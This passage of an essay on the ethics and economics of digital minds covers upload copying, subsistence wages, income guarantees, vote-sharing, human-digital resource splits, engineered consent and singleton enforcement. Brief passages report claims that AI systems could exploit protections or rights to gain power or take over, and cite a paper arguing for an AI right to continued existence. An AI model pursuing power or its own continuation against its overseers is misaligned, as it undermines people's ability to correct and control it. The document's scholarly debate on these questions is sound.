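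Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between size and welfare changed near human size. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though less so if the concept of welfare comes from human life. Even then, the best mind might not have a human structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, but blind people seem no less aware than sighted people and have the same moral status. An upload without this machinery might need less computation and be just as capable of a good life. The market might still preserve this machinery in the lawyer, because she reads contracts all day.

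If a huge population of insects had more pleasure in total than a smaller population of humans, utilitarianism would imply that we should create the insects, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion" and extends it to minds that are very unlikely to feel anything, such as those of nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each.

If every neuron takes the same hardware to emulate, the hardware that emulates one human brain could emulate nearly 300 million nematodes. Suppose each emulated nematode has a one in a million chance of being sentient and, if it is, has a hundredth of the lawyer's welfare. Its expected welfare is then 10^-8 of hers, so the nematodes' total expected welfare is about three times hers.

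Sebo calls this kind of result "Pascal's bugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises an ever larger reward until it outweighs the tiny chance that he will pay. The nematodes would all run on the same kind of program, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. If so, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are worth nearly three million lawyers, and otherwise they are worth nothing. A civilisation that filled the stars with them would therefore almost certainly create no welfare.

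Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept such conclusions in theory but may be able to avoid some of them in practice. For example, we know very little about how to give small creatures good lives, though he thinks this could change. He also describes an "artificial approach" to the far future, in which large solar-powered networks run minds that can feel pleasure, and thinks it could plausibly support many more minds than biological settlement, with better lives. Someone who finds the nematodes' chance of sentience too small to act on could ignore very low probabilities, but this means giving up standard decision theory.

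The post *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that small minds make the conclusion less disturbing. Anyone trying to produce as much value as possible will look for the simplest structure that has value, which might be a tiny, joyful creature rather than a human who barely gets by. One commenter answers that a minimal mind is just as repugnant as a large one that is minimally satisfied. Another suggests that the logical result would be "Happy Goo", tiny replicators that cover one planet after another and do nothing but have a great time. He thinks this discredits the whole project of maximising conscious states.

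As the post argues, a crowded world needn't be miserable. But making each mind happier doesn't remove every objection, as the reply shows, because many people want the future to contain more than happiness. They would see a universe filled with Happy Goo as a waste for much the same reason as one filled with identical contract lawyers.

### Whether the workers have to be the ones who benefit

The same post also questions an assumption behind the picture of a world of poor workers, that the people who produce wealth must be the people whose lives it improves. This is mostly true today, but the post argues that it needn't continue, just as a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to build its mining robots out of them. For example, modules that feel nothing might draft contracts, and their earnings could support lawyers who spend their days painting.

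The budget model gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. Suppose half the budget must pay for work and the other half supports minds that don't work, at the best share of 2.72z. If the workers are conscious lawyers at 1.1z, total welfare is about 250,000. If the workers feel nothing, it is about 202,000, because the lawyers' slightly good lives no longer add to the total. With conscious lawyers at 0.9z, the total would be about 138,000. So replacing conscious workers with unfeeling ones at the same cost raises the total only if the conscious workers' lives are below the zero line. If the unfeeling workers were much cheaper, the money saved could support more minds at 2.72z.

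According to the post, people will avoid suffering as far as they can when producing wealth. That is plausible if whoever controls the wealth cares about welfare. A lender who cares only about profit would use modules when they were cheaper, but have no reason to support the painters afterwards. A clan that spent half its earnings on painters would also grow more slowly than one that spent everything on more workers. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers could have the same modules and wealth but no painters.

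### Comparison with other futures

When asked whether people should work for his scenario or try to avoid it, Hanson replied that it depended on the alternative. That is sensible, because a future can be better than extinction and still much worse than another use of the same resources.

On the total view, an upload economy is better than extinction if the average life in it is above the zero line, but with the miserable 0.5 percent, extinction would be better. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could have a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can have a fate worse than death. In one study of seriously ill hospital patients, most considered some conditions worse than death, including incontinence and depending on a feeding tube. But extinction would also kill everyone alive and end their plans, so a comparison of future totals leaves out part of what is bad about it.

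If welfare requires experience, a rich world without conscious beings would have zero total welfare, the same as an empty one. A world of uploads living at 1.1z would be better than that on the total view, but worse on a view that requires lives to be well above the zero line before they add value. The world without conscious beings also has an advantage over any upload economy because nobody in it can be miserable.

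The comparison with a small, rich population depends on how that population uses its resources. If it uses the whole budget and gives each mind 10z, it has both a higher total and a higher average than the lawyers at 1.1z, so it is better on both the total and average views. But ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, who left nearly all the stars unused, would have a total of only 10^12, while 10^58 uploads with a welfare of 0.095 each would have a total of almost 10^57. On the total view, the small population would then be by far the greater waste.

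These alternatives may also be risky to pursue. Suppose an upload economy at 1.1z were guaranteed, but people could give it up for a chance q of dividing the same resources in the best way, with extinction if they fail. On the total view, the gamble is worthwhile if q is above about 0.24. If success would mean filling the universe with the minds described earlier, which are a hundred times more efficient, q would only need to be above about 0.0024. Few people would accept a 99.7 percent chance of extinction on these grounds, and those alive at the time would have an obvious complaint.

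People may not have to choose a single future for every star. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a very rich society could nearly satisfy many values with a small fraction of its wealth, because these values have diminishing returns. Someone who wants great music and philosophy to survive may need only one flourishing civilisation. A billionth of 10^20 stars is still 10^11 stars, about as many as in the Milky Way. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about reserving a small share for humans. Dividing the stars this way wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no amount of good can make up for extreme suffering elsewhere.

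Hanson judged the upload economy favourably by comparing it with life now. This comparison is fair if the energy and matter would otherwise go unused, but it is incomplete if other people could later use them to support better lives, because an upload economy that spread to the stars first would take them. Hanson doubted that people could choose between uploads, other artificial intelligence or neither. He thought they might at most make the upload economy arrive a bit sooner or more smoothly. A better division of these resources could be achieved only if somebody could stop each mind's share from falling to subsistence.

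## Limits on copying, income guarantees and central control

An obvious way to keep incomes above subsistence is to tax the economy and pay every mind a basic income. Suppose a fund pays out 100 trillion a year in equal shares, so that ten billion humans get 10,000 each. One upload also qualifies, and the number of its copies doubles every week:

| Week | Copies | Yearly payment per mind |
|---|---|---|
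| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 9,030 |
| 34 | 17 billion | 3,680 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 2,250 |
| 36 | 69 billion | 1,270 |
| 37 | 137 billion | 680 |

The payment hardly changes for most of this time. By week 34 there are more than ten billion copies, and from then on the payment roughly halves each week. By week 37 it no longer covers the 1,000 a year that each of our lawyer's copies needs. Humans who depended on it would have gone hungry earlier, because they cost more to keep alive.

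Bostrom expects any guaranteed minimum income scheme for freely copying uploads to go bankrupt very quickly, even with very fast economic growth. If the fund doubled every four weeks, the number of copies would still grow sixteenfold in that time, and each payment would fall to about an eighth of its previous size. The payments would also encourage copying. While each mind gets 10,000 a year and costs 1,000 to run, whoever controls a new copy's income gains up to 9,000. A shortage of computers would slow the doubling, but the computers' owners could then raise the rent and collect much of the money.

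Paying according to benefit would hurt humans even more. If a human needs 10,000 a year and a digital mind needs 27, then 27 buys either a day of human life or a year of digital life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a rule would send the payments to whichever minds are cheapest to run.

The fund could instead make one payment per original person, for her to share with her copies. It would then stay solvent, but a lawyer with a million copies would get about a hundredth of a unit for each of them.

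### Higher wages and fewer uploads

In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes and Hanson argued by email two years later, and *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) reproduces the exchange. Hughes wanted governments to redistribute from rich to poor, guarantee a basic income, and slow the transition if the economy began to double every few weeks. He also suggested laws to limit the working week to 50 hours, ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and reserve at least 30 percent of each upload's processing time for its own use.

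Hanson replied that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation, and had started with light regulation because that case is the easiest to analyse. He also argued that upload wages can stay far above the cost of making uploads only if somebody prevents most uploads from existing. He thought this would take population controls much harsher than China's.

The earlier demand curve for lawyers illustrates his point. If pay falls to the running cost of 1,000, there is work for 10,000 times the original number of lawyers. With a minimum wage of 10,000, there is work for only 100 times the original number, so raising pay tenfold prevents 99 of every 100 copies.

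Hughes objected that minimum wages and safety laws raise human pay without any population control. But he accepted that such laws would reduce the number of uploads, just as laws that sent children to school instead of to work gave parents less economic reason to have them. By then he and Hanson mostly agreed about the economics but disagreed about whether the copies never made count as a loss. Hughes held that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing so many such lives must count against high wages, though this need not be decisive.

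Hughes's rule about processing time would prevent far fewer lives than his opponent's argument implies. If a copy works for 70 percent of its time, a full year's work must cost clients 1,000/0.7, or about 1,430. On the same demand curve, clients then buy 4,900 times the original amount of work, which takes 7,000 times the original number of lawyers. The population is 30 percent smaller than without the rule, and each lawyer has 30 percent of her time free. The reduction would be smaller if rest made the lawyers more productive.

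### Who counts as poor

Hanson asked several times whom Hughes wanted to take from and whom he wanted to give to. Minds can be human or uploaded, rich or poor, and copied often or rarely, which makes eight classes. Suppose a human gets 20,000 a year and needs 15,000 to live. A lawyer has a million copies, each of which gets 1,000 a year and needs all of it. A sculptor has ten copies, each of which gets 5,000 and needs 1,000. Counted individually, the lawyer's copies are the poorest. If each set of copies counts as one person, the lawyer has a billion a year and the human is the poorest. Relative to their needs, the sculptor's copies are the richest, although each has only a quarter of the human's income. Hanson added that the poorest, in money terms, may be the uploads whom regulation would prevent from existing.

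Hughes first answered that "rich to poor will do nicely", regardless of how many copies people have or what they are made of. He later admitted that he didn't know whether a clan is one very rich individual or a great many very poor ones. He said liberal democracy relies on the idea that individuals are separate and continuous, which uploading would undermine. People can still help a copy who is clearly suffering without first ranking every clan, but a tax authority couldn't set any rate until it had decided whether to count clans or copies.

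Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because he expected them to diverge quickly. He also thought that humans who could become uploads but refuse have a weaker claim to extra money for their higher living costs. Hughes compared these people with disabled people who turn down a cure. He accepted Hanson's argument in principle, but disliked a politics that treats everyone who stays biological as undeserving. The comparison seems too harsh, because uploading isn't a safe treatment. Scanning would probably destroy the brain, and nobody can show that the upload would be conscious or the same person.

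### Bonds, quotas and votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same powers. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how fast anyone could do so, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would soon bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If these rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for uploads.

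Suppose the interest on a bond must cover a copy's running costs indefinitely. If those costs are 1,000 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, the bond must be 20,000. A lawyer who earns 2,000 a year and saves half of it needs about fourteen years to post one, so the number of copies would double every fourteen years instead of every week. At subsistence wages she could never afford one, and only people with capital could make copies. But the copies would be much freer than those in Hanson's scenario, because they could refuse a job and still pay for their hardware.

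A quota on copies can make their work more expensive without raising their incomes. Suppose the law allows only 100 times the original number of lawyers, and each lawyer's work then sells for 10,000. If investors hold the permits, they can give them to copies who will accept 1,000 and keep the other 9,000. To raise the copies' incomes, the law would have to add a minimum wage to the quota, or give each copy her own permit and forbid anyone to take it as a condition of creating her.

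A similar problem arises with voting. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. They had earlier suggested that anyone who makes copies should share her vote with them. If the lawyer makes 999 copies, each of the thousand gets a thousandth of a vote, so copying gives her no extra voting power.

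Over time, this rule could become very unfair. Suppose a thousand people were scanned and now have a trillion copies, alongside ten billion humans. If every copy had a full vote, the copies would outvote the humans by a hundred to one and could take their property. If the copies of each person shared one vote, they would have one ten-millionth of the total, even after living separate lives for centuries. Humans who could duplicate themselves might accept shared votes for new duplicates, but they seem less likely to accept them for ever. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. In this example, humans would control one chamber and copies the other, so each group could block the other's laws.

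All these rules require counting minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, lists parallel copies, merged memories and dormant programs among the reasons this may be difficult. *Artificial Persons* (2026) doubts that there is even a clear number of persons in a system that can copy itself and merge with others at will. Working uploads would often be easier to count, since each runs separately and earns its own wage. But a copy's owner might control how it voted. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that giving companies the right to vote could similarly give extra votes to whoever is in charge of them.

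Taking votes away from emulations also harms them. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma, an emulation whose makers train her to be content, has much the same stake in politics as a human adult. She must obey laws that she can't influence, and she can't own property or make contracts. The company even stops her from forming political opinions, to avoid annoying its customers.

### Recent proposals for rights

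*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for considering whether digital minds should have rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans. It also proposes a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on restarting a copy that has objected to being restarted. Such a ban would help the miserable lawyer whose owner reloads her every morning. The paper does not recommend granting as many rights as possible, since some could help digital minds take over. It also suggests minimum standards for the minds that people may create.

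*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that AI persons should have a right to continued existence. It argues that people would want this right in a social contract if they didn't know whether they would be human or digital, perhaps because they might one day upload. The right might include access to the energy needed to run, though the paper doesn't necessarily endorse this. A right to energy would be a form of income guarantee. If digital people could be copied freely, it would either exhaust the energy supply or force society to limit who can create new claimants.

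Existing institutions are poorly suited to these claims. According to *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, courts might have to deal with persons who think ten million times as fast as humans and act in one country while their hardware is in another. It also warns that AI systems could exploit badly designed protections to gain power. Some legislators want to rule out such claims in advance. *Ohio House Bill 469* discusses a bill of that kind, which would define AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation. That definition would probably include uploads.

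### Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

If digital minds are "super-beneficiaries", meaning they get far more welfare from resources than humans do, an impartial planner might want to leave humans nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. On the total view, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

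Whether humans would do that well depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose each tenfold rise in income above the zero line adds the same amount of welfare, and the zero line is at 1,000 a year. If humans would each get 10^10 a year by keeping everything, they would be seven tenfold steps above the line. With 0.01 percent of that, they would be three steps above it, which is 43 percent as good. Now suppose ten billion humans are dividing the energy of 10^20 stars like the Sun, and each human reaches the zero line at 100 watts. Keeping everything would put them about 35 steps above the line, and keeping 0.01 percent would put them about 31 steps above it, which is nearly 90 percent as good. The bargain is therefore much better for humans if it covers the stars as well as the economy on Earth. It is also better if people have little use for extra wealth beyond some point.

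In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several possible minimums. One would give every person a quadrillionth of all reachable resources, or 100,000 stars each if 10^20 stars are reachable. Another would leave present humanity in control of perhaps a tenth of everything.

None of these shares would protect the uploads on the other side of the bargain. If they could copy themselves freely, they might use 99.99 percent of the universe for lives at subsistence. Humans could also lose their agreed share, since they would keep it only as long as faster and far more numerous minds respected it.

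### Engineering minds to consent

Shulman and Bostrom consider, as one solution, creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They ask whether this would be objectionable even if the outcome were good. Many people would dislike a plan to edit human embryos so that the children grew up to defend their parents' property.

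They mention two ways digital minds may differ from human children. A programmer must give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And an engineered child might have buried wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, whereas a digital mind could be more unified, and its respect for humans could be one mild preference among many.

Both replies work better for minds designed from scratch than for uploads. An upload does have a default character, that of the person who was scanned. If an editor gives our lawyer a new devotion to human property rights, her old ambitions may remain and conflict with it. The editor could avoid this by copying only people who already respect those rights. That edits nobody's mind, but it still creates a majority that will vote as required.

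Bostrom and Shulman think that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they warn that consent may not protect a mind engineered to give it, and that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against making minds that will probably have miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. This standard is sensible because makers can engineer a mind to approve of its life without making that life good.

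### Taxes, subsidies and free riders

Changing which traits selection favours could achieve more than fixing everyone's motives. Bostrom doubts that anyone could keep fitness-maximising minds from appearing, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. A ban on outsourcing mental tasks would be possible, but it would also forbid the most productive uses. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Under such a tax, a lawyer might still buy arithmetic from a module because that saves so much, but she would have less reason to buy decisions.

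In the earlier example, type A grows by 10 percent per round and type B by 8 percent, because B spends more on pleasures that use more resources than they bring in. If half the population is type A, a tax of one percentage point on A's growth, transferred to B, makes both grow by 9 percent, and A's share of the population stops rising. When A is only 0.1 percent of the population, the tax must be nearly two points because it raises too little to help B much. But it burdens very few people, so it is easier to start the tax early, while A is still rare.

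Bostrom wants to keep eudaemonic agents from losing resources, but he doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of mind. Property-owning robots that feel nothing could make the economy so much larger that eudaemonic agents would have more resources in total, despite holding a smaller share.

Bostrom gives three reasons why the market would fail to protect painting without a subsidy, even though people who value it can pay for it themselves. Eudaemonic agents might lose their property through a coup or through laws that their richer rivals buy. They might also lose the race for unclaimed resources. Finally, their tastes might drift. He suggests that an upload could guard against drift by appointing a copy of herself to supervise any change to her mind and reverse it if the result is bad, though she would have to trust the copy to keep its own values.

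His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good. Suppose a million people each value it at 5, and a fund of 1,000,000 would secure it. They should all give 1, because each would get something worth five times that. But if one person's gift improves the chance of success by only one in a million, the gift is worth only 0.000005 to her, so she keeps her money and hopes the others pay. If everyone reasons this way, the painters disappear even though everyone wanted them to survive.

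### Whether it would take a singleton

A single country could collect these taxes, but Bostrom argues that it would fall behind. If its population grows by 9 percent per round while an untaxed rival that starts at the same size grows by 10 percent, the rival will be a thousand times as large after about 756 rounds. The first country might give up its subsidies as soon as it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long, because it has no outside competitors to overtake it when it spends resources on things that don't increase its power.

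Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance, or a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. A singleton could regulate a few dangerous kinds of mind and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. It could govern distant stars by sending out only settlers who deeply want to obey its basic laws and to create descendants who want the same. It could delay settlement until it knew how to make such minds reliably, though designing minds to want to obey is another form of engineered consent.

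Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", artificial minds that two rivals build or inspect together and trust to enforce an agreement. Two countries could use them to limit copying without merging their governments. If every power joined and nobody could leave, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though with less central authority than the word suggests.

His argument is strongest for resources that nobody owns yet. A country that can defend its borders may keep its painters indefinitely, even while its rivals fill the galaxy, so a singleton isn't needed to save some eudaemonic minds. But a rival a thousand times larger could probably break through the defences, and digital speed gives it many chances to try. If an upheaval happens once in 200 years of subjective time, minds that run at 1,000 times human speed will go through five in a calendar year.

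### What enforcement would cost

Hanson doubted that even a strong government could keep wages high. Suppose the hardware for an upload costs 1 a year and the legal wage is 100. A business with 10,000 workers would pay 1,000,000 a year in wages. The owner could instead make 10,000 secret copies of himself for 10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop this, inspectors would have to search every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. Governments would also have to prevent any country from becoming a refuge for cheap copies. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance.

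Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold, so he concluded that they would stay very low by today's standards. But in the logarithmic budget model from earlier, where the lawyer's subsistence income is 1.1 times the income that puts her on the zero line, a tenfold raise would increase her welfare from 0.095 to about 2.4. A government could therefore turn lives barely worth living into fairly good ones even if it couldn't bring wages back to human levels.

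Hughes thought technology would make enforcement cheaper. He broke the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far too many police. If trackers could catch every speeding driver, voters would have to decide whether they really wanted the limit. For uploads, the interval between inspections would matter a great deal, because a secret copy that doubled weekly would become 16 copies in four weeks and within a year could fill all the hardware its owner could hide.

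Searching the computer that runs an upload is like reading her mind, because her thoughts are stored there. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that looks at everything, reports only whether there is a crime, and then erases its memory of the search. Everyone could examine its source code. Better encryption might still hide some copies. But without inspections, an owner could imprison or torment minds that nobody else knows exist, so uploads may need inspectors at least as much as tax authorities do.

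The same powers could support a tyranny. Bostrom admits that a singleton would increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime while reducing other dangers. A treaty bot could enforce a dictator's orders as reliably as it could protect a minority's rights. Bostrom and Shulman would put automated security forces under the joint control of several groups, which might prevent a coup but wouldn't help if the groups agreed on a bad policy.

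A singleton could also prevent useful change. Bostrom answers that it could allow experiments because it could still intervene if one went wrong. With weekly doubling, however, it would have to notice the danger within weeks. It would also have to decide which minds deserve subsidies without a reliable test for consciousness, and uploads would have a financial reason to pass whatever test it chose. If it subsidised unfeeling minds that talked convincingly about art, it could bring about the empty world it was meant to prevent.

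Finally, a strict limit prevents many lives that might have been good. How much this matters depends on whether creating a good life makes the world better, and on what happens to the resources the missing copies would have used. If the owners leave the resources idle, the limit only reduces the number of lives. If the remaining copies receive them, even someone who accepts the total view could favour a limit, because fewer, richer minds may have more welfare in total.
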